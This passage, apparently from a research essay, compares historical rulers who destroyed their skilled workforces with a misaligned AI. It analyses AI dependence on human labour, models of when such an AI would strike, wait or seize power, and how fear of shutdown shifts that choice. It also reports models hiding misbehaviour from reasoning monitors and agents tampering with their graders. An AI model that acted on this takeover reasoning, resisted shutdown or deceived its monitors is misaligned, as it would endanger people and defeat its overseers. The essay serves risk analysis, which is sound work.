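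A shortage of replacements explains more of the reversals than the other triggers do. Stalin had too few engineers in 1931, and by late 1941 Germany could not bring its soldiers home to work in the factories. But the colonists on Hispaniola responded to their shortage by enslaving people from elsewhere, and Stalin stopped the mass arrests in 1938 even though he had plenty of graduates.

Germany in the winter of 1941–1942 offers the best comparison, because the same government treated two groups differently during the same labour shortage. It decided to keep Soviet prisoners alive for work, though it did this badly, while continuing to murder Jews. In January 1942, Himmler told the concentration camps to expect up to 150,000 Jewish prisoners because Soviet ones were no longer available, but this only postponed many of their deaths. A shortage could therefore change a policy that rested mainly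 on a mistaken forecast, but not one that the leaders valued for its own sake.

This is only one comparison, and the table has too few cases to separate the effects of the triggers. Five possible triggers, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, but the table has only ten cases, several of them involving the same ruler. Historians also identified most of the triggers afterwards, from documents written by people who had reasons to hide their motives. The table probably leaves out the quickest reversals too, because a government that stopped at the first warning would not have caused a disaster for historians to study.

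## Would a misaligned AI destroy the people it depends on?

Stalin could release an imprisoned engineer when he needed one, but an AI that had killed everyone would have nobody to bring back. If it killed people while it still depended on them, it would destroy itself too. Researchers disagree about whether a capable AI would make that mistake, and about how much longer AI will need people.

### What AI systems still need people for

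In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, defined self-sufficient AI in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. By her definition, AI systems are self-sufficient if they could keep copying themselves indefinitely after every human had died, using the chips, power plants, factories and robots already in place.

Whether an AI needs people depends on what people have built as well as on how capable the AI is. An AI might know how to run a power station but have no robots there to do the work. Cotra expects companies to close such gaps quickly, because automating their own supply chains would save them time and money.

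For now, people run the power stations and the grid, and they repair the buildings that house AI chips. In a 2023 post for the research group AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger estimated that GPUs, the chips that run most AI systems, last about five to seven years before wearing out. To make new ones, people mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch circuits into the wafers with lithography machines. A few companies in different parts of the world dominate each step, and much of what their engineers know is tacit.

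Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems. In a later essay in Planned Obsolescence, she describes three stages by which machines could take over a sector such as farming or chip making:

| Stage | What would happen if the people were removed |
|---|---|
| Before adequacy | Output would stop |
| Adequacy | Machines would keep producing something, perhaps very little |
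| Parity | Output would fall by less than if the machines were removed |
| Supremacy | Output would rise |

She thinks no major sector of the economy has reached adequacy yet, though AI research may be close. AI becomes self-sufficient at about the time the whole business of producing and running AI reaches adequacy. Killing everyone then would no longer be suicidal, but the AI could still lose most of its output. Even a self-sufficient AI might therefore have an economic reason to keep people alive until AI reaches supremacy.

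### The case for waiting

Heninger was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with a very powerful AI would be at least as deadly as if everybody "suddenly falls over dead within the same second." Heninger objects that both sides can lose a conflict. If everyone died in a world like today's, the power would fail and nobody would make new chips, so the AI would probably die too.

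He considers several ways around this. The AI might work out how to run its supply chain alone, but until it had tested every step, it would be risking its future on skills it had never used. Robots with hands as good as ours would not remove the risk, since people have such hands and still need years to learn a trade. The AI could practise first, but people would notice an AI making chips or running a power grid much more easily than one lying about its goals. It could also force or persuade the skilled workers to cooperate, but there are many of them, spread around the world.

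Heninger's argument applies only to an AI with long-term goals, because it has to survive to pursue them. He grants that an AI without such goals might not care about dying, but thinks it would also have less reason to seize the world's resources. His argument doesn't cover an AI that wants people dead as an end in itself, and he accepts that humans sometimes commit murder-suicide.

One commenter on the post agreed that an AI would need people for some time, but thought Heninger had overstated the obstacles because he had not tried to solve them from the AI's point of view. Scavenging is one possible solution. Suppose a capable AI could run on a single GPU, powered by a solar panel, and control a few robots. After everyone died, the robots could collect chips and panels from houses and data centres, and each working set could run another copy. Solar panels often last 25 years or more, which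 would give the AI decades to learn how to make chips. It could also use slow, simple machines that no company would find profitable.

This plan would fail if the robots broke down before they could repair each other. It would also fail if the AI needed a whole data centre to perform well, because the grid would probably collapse within days or weeks. The disagreement therefore depends heavily on how much computing power a capable AI needs, which may fall as software improves.

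Readers raised other objections on the forum LessWrong, where the post appeared as *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI stands for transformative AI). One argued that an AI able to kill everyone at once would probably have foreseen the problem and secured its independence first. Another expected that the easiest route to self-sufficiency would involve keeping some people alive, possibly for generations. A third worried that a weaker system could wreck communications and power supplies without anticipating that it would then have no one to call for maintenance.

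That last scenario is the hardest for Heninger's argument to rule out. The AI he describes waits because it understands its own supply chain, but a system could become dangerous before it gained that understanding.

### Taking power while people still do the work

An AI that needs workers could still take control of them. Cotra thinks AI systems might rule the world while people kept doing essential physical jobs. The systems could also become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what they lacked.

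RAND, an American policy research organisation, published a report on extinction risk in 2025. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, explains the findings in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team hypothesised that no scenario made AI a conclusive extinction threat, then tried to disprove this by working out how AI could kill everyone. It judged extinction very hard to bring about but not impossible. People are numerous and widely scattered, so even a disease that killed 99.99% of them would leave more than 800,000 alive.

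The team concluded that to cause human extinction, an AI would have to aim at it, control the physical systems that could cause it, persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and carry on without people. The last requirement gives an AI a further reason to become self-sufficient first, because it would have to keep pursuing the survivors after the economy had collapsed.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI already in control would be in no hurry to cause extinction. Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise allows for extinction long after a takeover, for example when the AI gains a new capability. Dependence on people may therefore delay extinction without preventing it.

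*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models how well people would fare while AI still depends on them. In the model, people and AI bargain over a fixed stock of resources. The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its productivity it would keep without people. An AI that doesn't care about people will give up at most 1 − θ of the resources to keep them working, because if it gave up more, it would do better alone.

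Suppose people need a fifth of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI, and less than that to keep working. If θ is 0.3, the AI would give up as much as 70%, so a deal could benefit both sides. If θ is 0.9, it would give up at most 10%, leaving people worse off than before AI. Even at a low θ, an AI that bargains well might give people only enough to keep them working. Mohseni concludes that AI's dependence on people can allow more time to align it but can't replace alignment.

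*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) is slightly more hopeful about an AI that cannot repair itself. In their model, AI systems that share hardware and software sometimes fail together, and people restore them. If AI harms people and their numbers fall, they can restore fewer systems. AI then becomes less common and does less harm, so the human population never falls to zero. But this protection works only when the harm is gradual, because an AI that killed everyone in a week would break down too late to save anyone.

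### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks AI could become self-sufficient within five years and is more likely than not to do so within ten. The journalist Timothy B. Lee's median estimate is fifty years, with less than a 10% chance that it happens within twenty years and a 10–20% chance that it never happens. They explain their reasons in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine Asterisk.

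Lee has written about robots for years and has seen them spread slowly even when they worked. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots were delivering lunch. They seemed about to spread everywhere but still haven't. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid robot with all the abilities of a person to a hundred million or a billion cheap, repairable ones.

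He also doubts that the robots on sale today are close to that starting point. Human hands are full of touch sensors and can pick up an object without crushing it. A human body can work for decades and heals from cuts, while a robot may need repairs after a few days. Companies often do better with a simple fixed robot that does most of a job and a person who does the rest. That arrangement could automate 95% or 99% of the work and still leave people indispensable.

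Cotra thinks the main problem with today's robots is the AI that controls them. If AI gets much better at learning unfamiliar tasks, it could do more with existing robot bodies. She also takes seriously the possibility that a very intelligent AI could bypass humanoid robots by designing tiny self-copying machines, perhaps partly biological. Lee thinks those might take decades to develop.

They disagree about chip factories too. Lee thought that if all the industry's employees vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity could need decades to restart it. Cotra replied that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on what those employees know, and that a capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

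Lee's delivery robots are weak evidence about chip factories, where automation could be worth far more than it is in lunch delivery. His argument is stronger for work such as climbing telephone poles or connecting cables in crawl spaces, which is scattered across the world and may not repay the cost of a robot. But an AI that needed only to survive could abandon some of this work, because unlike a company, it wouldn't have to keep customers connected.

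Lee and Cotra both expect AI to need fewer skilled people before it can do without people altogether. Lee thinks an AI could run a society in which workers wore cameras and earpieces and followed its instructions, a decade or more before robots could replace them. He thinks such a society would still need tens of millions of workers, while Cotra thinks thousands might eventually be enough. If she is right, an AI might need to coerce or recruit only a small group.

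### Robots and chip factories in late 2026

Manufacturers shipped more than 38,000 humanoid robots in the first nine months of 2026, including more than 16,000 in the third quarter, according to Counterpoint Research figures on the trade site HumanoidMegaHub. Theme parks, shops and other public venues accounted for most of the recent growth. Tesla's Optimus robot was due to ship in 2027.

Counts of humanoid robot shipments are uncertain. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives two worldwide estimates for the first half of the year, 19,100 and more than 22,000, and another of over 30,000 for Chinese makers alone. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026) gives an even higher Chinese industry figure and reports that some robots were working on trial factory lines.

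Even the highest count is far smaller than the workforce Cotra and Lee have in mind. If AI needed 20 million workers and each robot could replace one, 38,000 robots would replace about one worker in 500. But production is growing fast, and Counterpoint's figure for the first half of 2026 was nearly four times that of a year earlier. If manufacturers built 50,000 robots in 2026 and doubled production every year, their total output would pass 20 million in 2034, within Cotra's ten years.

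That calculation assumes the robots can do the work and do not wear out. If each lasted two years, a workforce of 20 million would need 10 million replacements a year. The Chinese manufacturer AgiBot had built 20,000 humanoids by September. It told the Global Times that making a prototype, designing for mass production and setting up long-term maintenance are "entirely separate challenges" (*Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026).

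Lee said a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots would be a sign that he was wrong, even if they were not very good. That rise may have begun, but a robot that greets visitors at a theme park is poor evidence that robots can maintain a power station. Lee also wanted to see robots become cheaper and easier to repair.

It is harder to say how close chipmaking is to running without people. Modern chip factories already move wafers between machines automatically, but engineers and technicians still adjust and repair the machines. Cotra wants someone to work out how automated the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC is, then do the same for the rest of the supply chain and track how many people AI still needs.

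### Whether to strike or wait

An AI that knows it needs people may still strike if waiting is dangerous. Suppose a misaligned AI can either kill everyone now or wait until it is self-sufficient. Let *s* be the chance that it would survive without people if it struck now, and *h* the chance that people would stop it while it waited. To keep things simple, assume that the attack itself would succeed, that being stopped is as bad for the AI as dying out, and that if nobody stops it, it eventually gets what it wants. Striking then works with probability *s* and waiting with probability 1 − *h*, so striking pays if:

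*s* > 1 − *h*

These invented numbers show two different reasons why an AI might strike:

| *h* | Chance of success if it waits | *s*, as the AI believes | *s*, in fact | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 60% | 0.7 | 0.1 | Strikes by mistake |
| 0.4 | 60% | 0.1 | 0.1 | Waits |
| 0.95 | 5% | 0.1 | 0.1 | Strikes without being mistaken |

In the first row, the AI overestimates its independence and gives up a 60% chance of success for a 10% chance. In the last row, the AI knows that it will probably die but expects to do even worse by waiting. Heninger's argument would deter the first AI if it learned in time how much it depends on people, but it would not deter the last.

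The risk to a misaligned AI of waiting to attack depends partly on what people do. They might discover its goals and shut it down, or build a rival, a danger raised in *But why would the AI kill us?*, another LessWrong essay. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people may hesitate to switch off a system that runs their finance, medicine or logistics. This dependence makes waiting safer for the AI, which could delay an attack but also give the AI time to become self-sufficient.

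Better monitoring also has mixed effects. It gives people a better chance of stopping the AI, but an AI that expects them to catch it has more reason to strike first. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) finds that if an AI would gain from fighting, people who realise this have a strong incentive to shut it down, so there is no stable peace. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) considers an AI that could gradually build its own industry in space, and so has less need to confront people early. But that industry would also remove its need for people.

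Waiting can become the better choice for an AI if being stopped is not a total loss. Suppose people promised to give an AI a tenth of what it wanted if it surrendered, and it believed them. In the last row of the table, waiting would then be worth 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1, or about 0.145, more than the 0.1 from striking. Mohseni recommends that people and AI make binding commitments while people can still halt its development, because the AI will have more bargaining power later. Mohseni also warns against halting an AI just because it is capable, since that gives even well-aligned systems a reason to hide their abilities.

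The AI may also have a third option: seizing power and keeping people working. In the last row of the table, this would beat both striking and waiting if it had a 20% chance of success. If a deadly attack might fail, as RAND's work suggests, killing everyone looks even worse by comparison. Dependence on people is therefore a better argument against early extinction than against an early takeover.

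Mohseni, like Cotra, wants people to track how much AI still depends on them, as well as how capable it is. A misaligned AI could use these measurements too. An overconfident AI might decide to wait after seeing how much it still needed people, but a patient one would find it easier to judge when it no longer had to wait.

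## How far the comparison with AI holds

No AI has governed a country, so people trying to predict how one would behave often turn to history. A catalogue of precedents for thirteen dangers of superintelligent AI, posted online in January 2026, includes Stalin's labour camps, Nazi forced labour and the Great Leap Forward. It cites the camps as evidence that a state can extract output through suffering, and the Leap as evidence that leaders may press on when insiders expect disaster. Its nearest example of a damaging purge is Trofim Lysenko's campaign against Soviet geneticists, which it presents as a case of leaders preferring flattering theories to facts.

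The catalogue's comparisons often involve dependence, usually that of people on AI. Roman emperors relied on the Praetorian Guard, which killed some of them, and Carthage relied on mercenaries who revolted over their pay. AI corresponds to the soldiers in both cases. Cancer is a closer match for an AI that destroys the people it needs, because a tumour diverts the body's blood supply to itself and dies when the body does. But a tumour cannot plan, so it resembles a careless AI more than one that understands its own supply chain.

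Such a long list leaves little room to check each case. It explains the Soviet camps by the labour they supplied, but Davies and colleagues attribute the mass arrests of 1937–1938 to politics.

Another essay compares AI with the Mamluks, enslaved boys whom Egypt's sultans bought abroad and trained for ten to fifteen years as loyal soldiers. In 1250 a new sultan, Turanshah, threatened to purge their senior officers, and they killed him. They then ruled Egypt for 267 years. This is a good precedent for a takeover by trained servants. It is a poor precedent for the destruction of a workforce, because the Mamluks left Egypt's farmers and merchants at work. They also kept buying recruits from abroad, since their own sons were born free and could not normally join them.

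*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) takes Chile's 1973 military coup as a precedent for a sudden AI takeover. The coup shows how fast control of a country can change hands. But Chile's generals needed other Chileans to keep working, so their success is not evidence that a new ruler could manage without a country's workers.

### The case against arguing from analogy

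*Analogy Bank for AI Safety* describes an argument by analogy as the inference that if one thing leads to a certain result, another that is similar enough in the relevant ways should too. Stalin arrested engineers he needed, so an AI that resembled Stalin might do the same. But the AI would have to share whatever led Stalin to make those arrests, and historians still disagree about what that was.

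*Analogy Bank for AI Safety* refers readers to Matthew Barnett, who thinks people should largely stop using analogies as arguments about AI. Barnett accepts that they can explain an idea or give a mental picture, but objects that people choose analogies to suit their conclusions. A writer who wants to make AI seem dangerous compares it to a chimpanzee that may one day attack its owner, when a golden retriever would be just as valid. Comparing AI to Pol Pot is open to the same objection. Barnett also expects AI systems to develop gradually, with people testing and selecting them, which is nothing like how the Khmer Rouge came to power.

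Some readers replied that Barnett's own forecast also rests on intuition, and that an analogy at least makes the reasoning visible. One suggested always pairing an analogy with a plausible alternative and explaining which fits better.

Policymakers use these comparisons too. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* warns that people adopt or attack metaphors so quickly that they often confuse each other, and that the choice of metaphor can affect how governments regulate AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) is more favourable, finding that a historical comparison can warn people what not to do even when the two technologies differ greatly.

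It is more useful to ask which differences between AI and these regimes would change the outcome than to dismiss every precedent because AI is different. Anyone can imagine an AI clever enough to escape the problems that Stalin or Pol Pot could not, but if that settled the matter, no historical evidence could ever count against the prediction.

### Knowledge

An AI ruler could avoid much of the dictator's dilemma. It could count trucks from satellite images and read a power station's instruments directly, whereas Mao relied on officials who feared for their jobs. It could also send copies of itself as inspectors.

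But instruments can mislead too. The computer worm Stuxnet destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings. People living under an AI would have good reasons to try to falsify its readings, either to hide food from the AI or to sabotage it.

Other AIs might also deceive a ruling AI. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment in which researchers penalised AI models for misbehaviour that appeared in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping. Lo and Zhao also describe a 2026 test at OpenAI in which many of about 1,200 AI agents tried to fool or tamper with the system that graded them. A ruling AI that punished its subordinate systems for bad results could therefore receive false reports like those Mao received in 1958, even if none of those systems felt fear.

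An AI could check everything, but checking takes time and effort. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) compares today's managers, who read AI summaries, with emperors who could not see their whole territory or read every report. Approving a polished draft is easier than going back to the records. An AI could read far more than any emperor, but it would also be trying to manage much more.

Tacit knowledge is a harder problem than false reporting because it can be missing even when everyone is honest. Lee suspects that American chip factories struggle mainly because Taiwanese expertise is hard to transfer, even though the experts are alive and willing to help. An AI might read every manual and still not know what the manuals left out. A missing skill may go unnoticed until a machine breaks, whereas Mao could have checked a harvest report by opening the granary.

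If Cotra is right that companies will train AI on what skilled workers know, an AI would probably know more about its dependence on those workers than Pol Pot did about his. Its remaining mistakes would mostly involve rare repairs and emergencies, on which it had the least data.

### Replacements

The biggest difference between AI and the historical regimes is how quickly a skill can spread. Training an engineer took years under Stalin, but once one AI system has learned to repair a turbine, its developers can copy the skill to every similar system almost at once. In September 2026, OpenAI ran about 10,000 AI agents on a single mathematical problem. A lasting shortage of specialists is therefore much less likely with AI.

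Copies also share their weaknesses, as in Lo and Zhao's model. Suppose a hundred power stations suffer the same unusual fault, and each operator has a 5% chance of mishandling it. If a hundred engineers with different training run the stations, about five stations will probably fail. If a hundred copies of one AI run them and respond identically, there is a 95% chance that none will fail and a 5% chance that all will. The average number of failures is the same, but a country can more easily survive losing five power stations than losing all hundred.

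However quickly skills can spread, robots and factories take time to build. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate between Cotra and Lee, asked how anyone could separate AI chipmaking from the thousands of other industries that supply parts for it. Companies have less reason to automate a small valve supplier than a chip factory. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do most of this work, so the answer to Collier's question depends on how well those robots can do jobs they weren't trained for.

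Rapid copying could even increase an AI's need for people for a time. In Lo and Zhao's model, a growing AI population has to share the limited help available from people after a breakdown. The Khmer Rouge had too few trained people for a shrinking economy, while an AI might have too few for a fast-growing one.

### Outside help and outside enemies

Most of the historical regimes could make up some of their losses from elsewhere. Cambodia imported machinery and engineers from China, colonists on Hispaniola bought captives from Africa, and Germany took millions of workers from the countries it occupied. An AI that had killed everyone could not do any of this, so a mistake that a colony survived might be fatal to the AI.

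However, AI would inherit everything people left behind. A worldwide stock of spare parts, fuel and vehicles might keep a small AI population going for years, much as foreign supplies kept the Khmer Rouge going. The parts would help only if the AI could find, move and install them, which the builders of the Kampong Som refinery struggled to do.

The comparison with foreign aid works better for an AI that controls only part of the world. It could trade with companies or governments elsewhere and, because the people it relied on lived outside its territory, might wrongly conclude that it no longer needed people. The Khmer Rouge similarly boasted of self-reliance while they depended on China.

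Vietnam ended Pol Pot's rule by invading, but after a worldwide takeover there would also be no outside power left to remove an AI that was ruining its own economy. However, an AI without enemies would not have Stalin's fear of war as a reason for a purge. Rival AI systems could bring back both the threat of removal and the fear of war.

### Time

Human rulers could live for a while on what their victims had already produced. An AI's supplies would run down at very different speeds:

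| Supply | How long it might last without the workers |
|---|---|
| Stored grain | Months, usually until the next harvest |
| Ordinary factory machines | Months to years, with more and more breakdowns |
| Electricity from the grid | Days or weeks |
| Diesel for a data centre's generators | Often one to three days |
| AI chips | About five to seven years in normal use |
| Solar panels | 25 years or more |

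These figures are rough, and the grid could fail sooner or later depending on how much of it was automatic. Electricity is the AI's nearest equivalent to food, but nobody can store months of it for a large data centre the way a state can store grain in a good year. The Khmer Rouge had more than three years to notice that their policies were failing, while an AI that struck too early might have only a few days to find out what it had misjudged.

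An AI that secured its own power supply would have much longer to learn how to make new chips than Germany had to replace the Soviet prisoners it starved. If the AI's chips last six years and their ages are evenly spread, half would still work after three years. The AI could then do as much as before if its software had become twice as efficient.

### Motive

Germany killed Jewish workers it needed mainly because of racial doctrine, and an AI need not have any such doctrine. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that whether AI will hate people is the wrong question, because a system can do great harm by pursuing a badly specified goal or seeking resources. The Nazi case is therefore weak evidence about AI, except about an AI that wanted people dead as an end in itself.

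The Mamluks and Stalin killed people they saw as threats. Such fear is easier to imagine in an AI, if fear only means acting to avoid shutdown. Hispaniola better illustrates indifference. Its colonists wanted gold and took too little care of the people who dug it, much as an AI might take water or electricity that people needed.

An economist, Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that greed could protect people. Thompson borrows from theories of predatory government, in which a ruler with a secure hold on a country prefers to tax it, because people who lose everything stop producing. In the model, an AI far stronger than people can seize everything now or take a smaller share every year. It prefers to tax when:

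*δ* × (*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

Here *S* is what the AI gets by seizing everything in the first year, *s* is what it can take in each later year from the people it has robbed, and *T* is the yearly tax. The discount factor *δ* is how much a unit of income next year is worth to the AI compared with a unit now.

Suppose *S* is 100, *s* is 10 and *T* is 40. An AI with a *δ* of 0.9 would tax people, because all the future taxes are worth 400 to it today and seizing everything is worth only 190. Suppose it then sees a 40% chance each year that people will shut it down, whichever policy it chooses. That lowers its effective *δ* to 0.54. Taxing is then worth about 87 and seizing about 112, so it would seize everything.

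Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. But a fear of shutdown could make it act impatiently, as the colonists on Hispaniola did when they expected officials to take their workers away.

Thompson also argues that people could protect themselves by moving to a rival AI that took less. The Huguenots moved to rival countries, but Louis XIV kept his policy because he cared more about religious unity than about lost weavers. People who couldn't leave might still withhold their work until the AI paid in advance. Skilled Moriscos turned down even a favourable offer to stay behind in Valencia. But the Khmer Rouge and the SS forced people to work under threat of death, and an AI might do the same.

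Thompson's argument is strongest for an AI that wants what people produce and expects to stay in power. If the AI is self-sufficient and indifferent to people, Thompson suggests paying it to limit the harm it causes. Payment would work only if people still had something the AI wanted.

### The rulers who kept their skilled people

The ten cases of destruction and reversal in the earlier table don't show how often rulers destroy the people they depend on, because historians and AI researchers chose them for the damage done. Many rulers distrusted or despised skilled people and exploited them without destroying them. The Soviet government employed the tsar's engineers through most of the 1920s. The Manchus, who conquered China in 1644, kept many officials of the dynasty they had overthrown, and the British East India Company taxed Indian farmers and weavers for its own profit.

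Leaving out such cases could change the conclusion. If ten rulers destroyed their skilled workforce, the mistake was common if only twenty were ever in this position, but rare if a thousand were. Studying only the ten disasters can't show which is true.

A fair sample would start with every ruler who controlled a skilled group, needed it and had some reason to remove it. Researchers would have to choose the cases before looking at what happened next. They would record what the ruler knew, whether replacements were available and how secure the ruler felt. They would count each group under a ruler separately, since Germany treated Soviet prisoners and Jewish workers differently. They would also include small purges that a government quickly abandoned, although these are the hardest to find.

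The surviving documents would still give a distorted picture of these regimes. The Allies captured German files in 1945, so historians can read Himmler's answer to his generals, while many Soviet military files remain closed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* cites a similar warning by Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) about biases in the historical record.

No such sample exists for purges, but Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, tried something similar for AI risk in general. The paper collected groups of past events that the arrival of superhuman AI might resemble, including the spread of new species, major inventions and defective products. Combining these groups in different ways gave estimates of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6 for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2070. Estimates of the share of humanity's resources that AI would control ranged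 from 5% to 60%.

The wide range reflects a problem that critics call "reference-class tennis", in which each side answers the other's comparison with one it prefers. Freitas-Groff replies that the exercise still shows which comparisons a high or low estimate depends on. For example, the risk looks much worse if AI resembles humans arriving among other animals than if it resembles a new product. Adding a sample of rulers would be useful, but researchers would still have to decide how closely an AI resembles a ruler.

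### What recovery would need

Suppose a misaligned AI took control, removed many of the people who ran its supply chain, and then broke down while some people were still alive. Lo and Zhao's model allows for survivors, but it counts them without representing their skills. Cambodia after 1979 gives some idea of the difference that skills make.

Cambodia's rice farmers could return to their own methods because only a few years had passed. People who had lived under an AI for thirty years might never have farmed without its instructions. If they had worked with cameras and earpieces, as Lee imagines, they might know how to turn a valve but not when. Modern farms also need fuel, fertiliser and spare parts, which most Cambodian rice farmers had managed without.

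The survivors would first need food, clean water and people able to teach. Half-trained people would be valuable, as Cambodia's returning medical students were. Suppose 50 doctors survived and each could train four more in seven years while still treating patients. If none died, there would be 250 doctors after seven years and 1,250 after fourteen. Cambodia replaced its doctors faster because it had those students and could bring in foreign specialists. After a worldwide collapse, help could come only from places that had lost fewer skilled people.

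*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that preparations for recovery have to begin before the failure, and that a recovered civilisation need not have the same technology as today's. Survivors could do without AI chips for a long time. Printed repair manuals would be much more useful to them, since nobody can read files in a data centre without power, and so would small power stations that can start without electricity from the grid. Some people would also have to keep practising essential trades by hand even while AI could do them more cheaply.

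If the survivors restarted a data centre, they might also restart the AI, so they would need to know which machines to leave switched off. Cambodians did not have this problem in 1979, when an engineer could restart a power station without returning Pol Pot to power.
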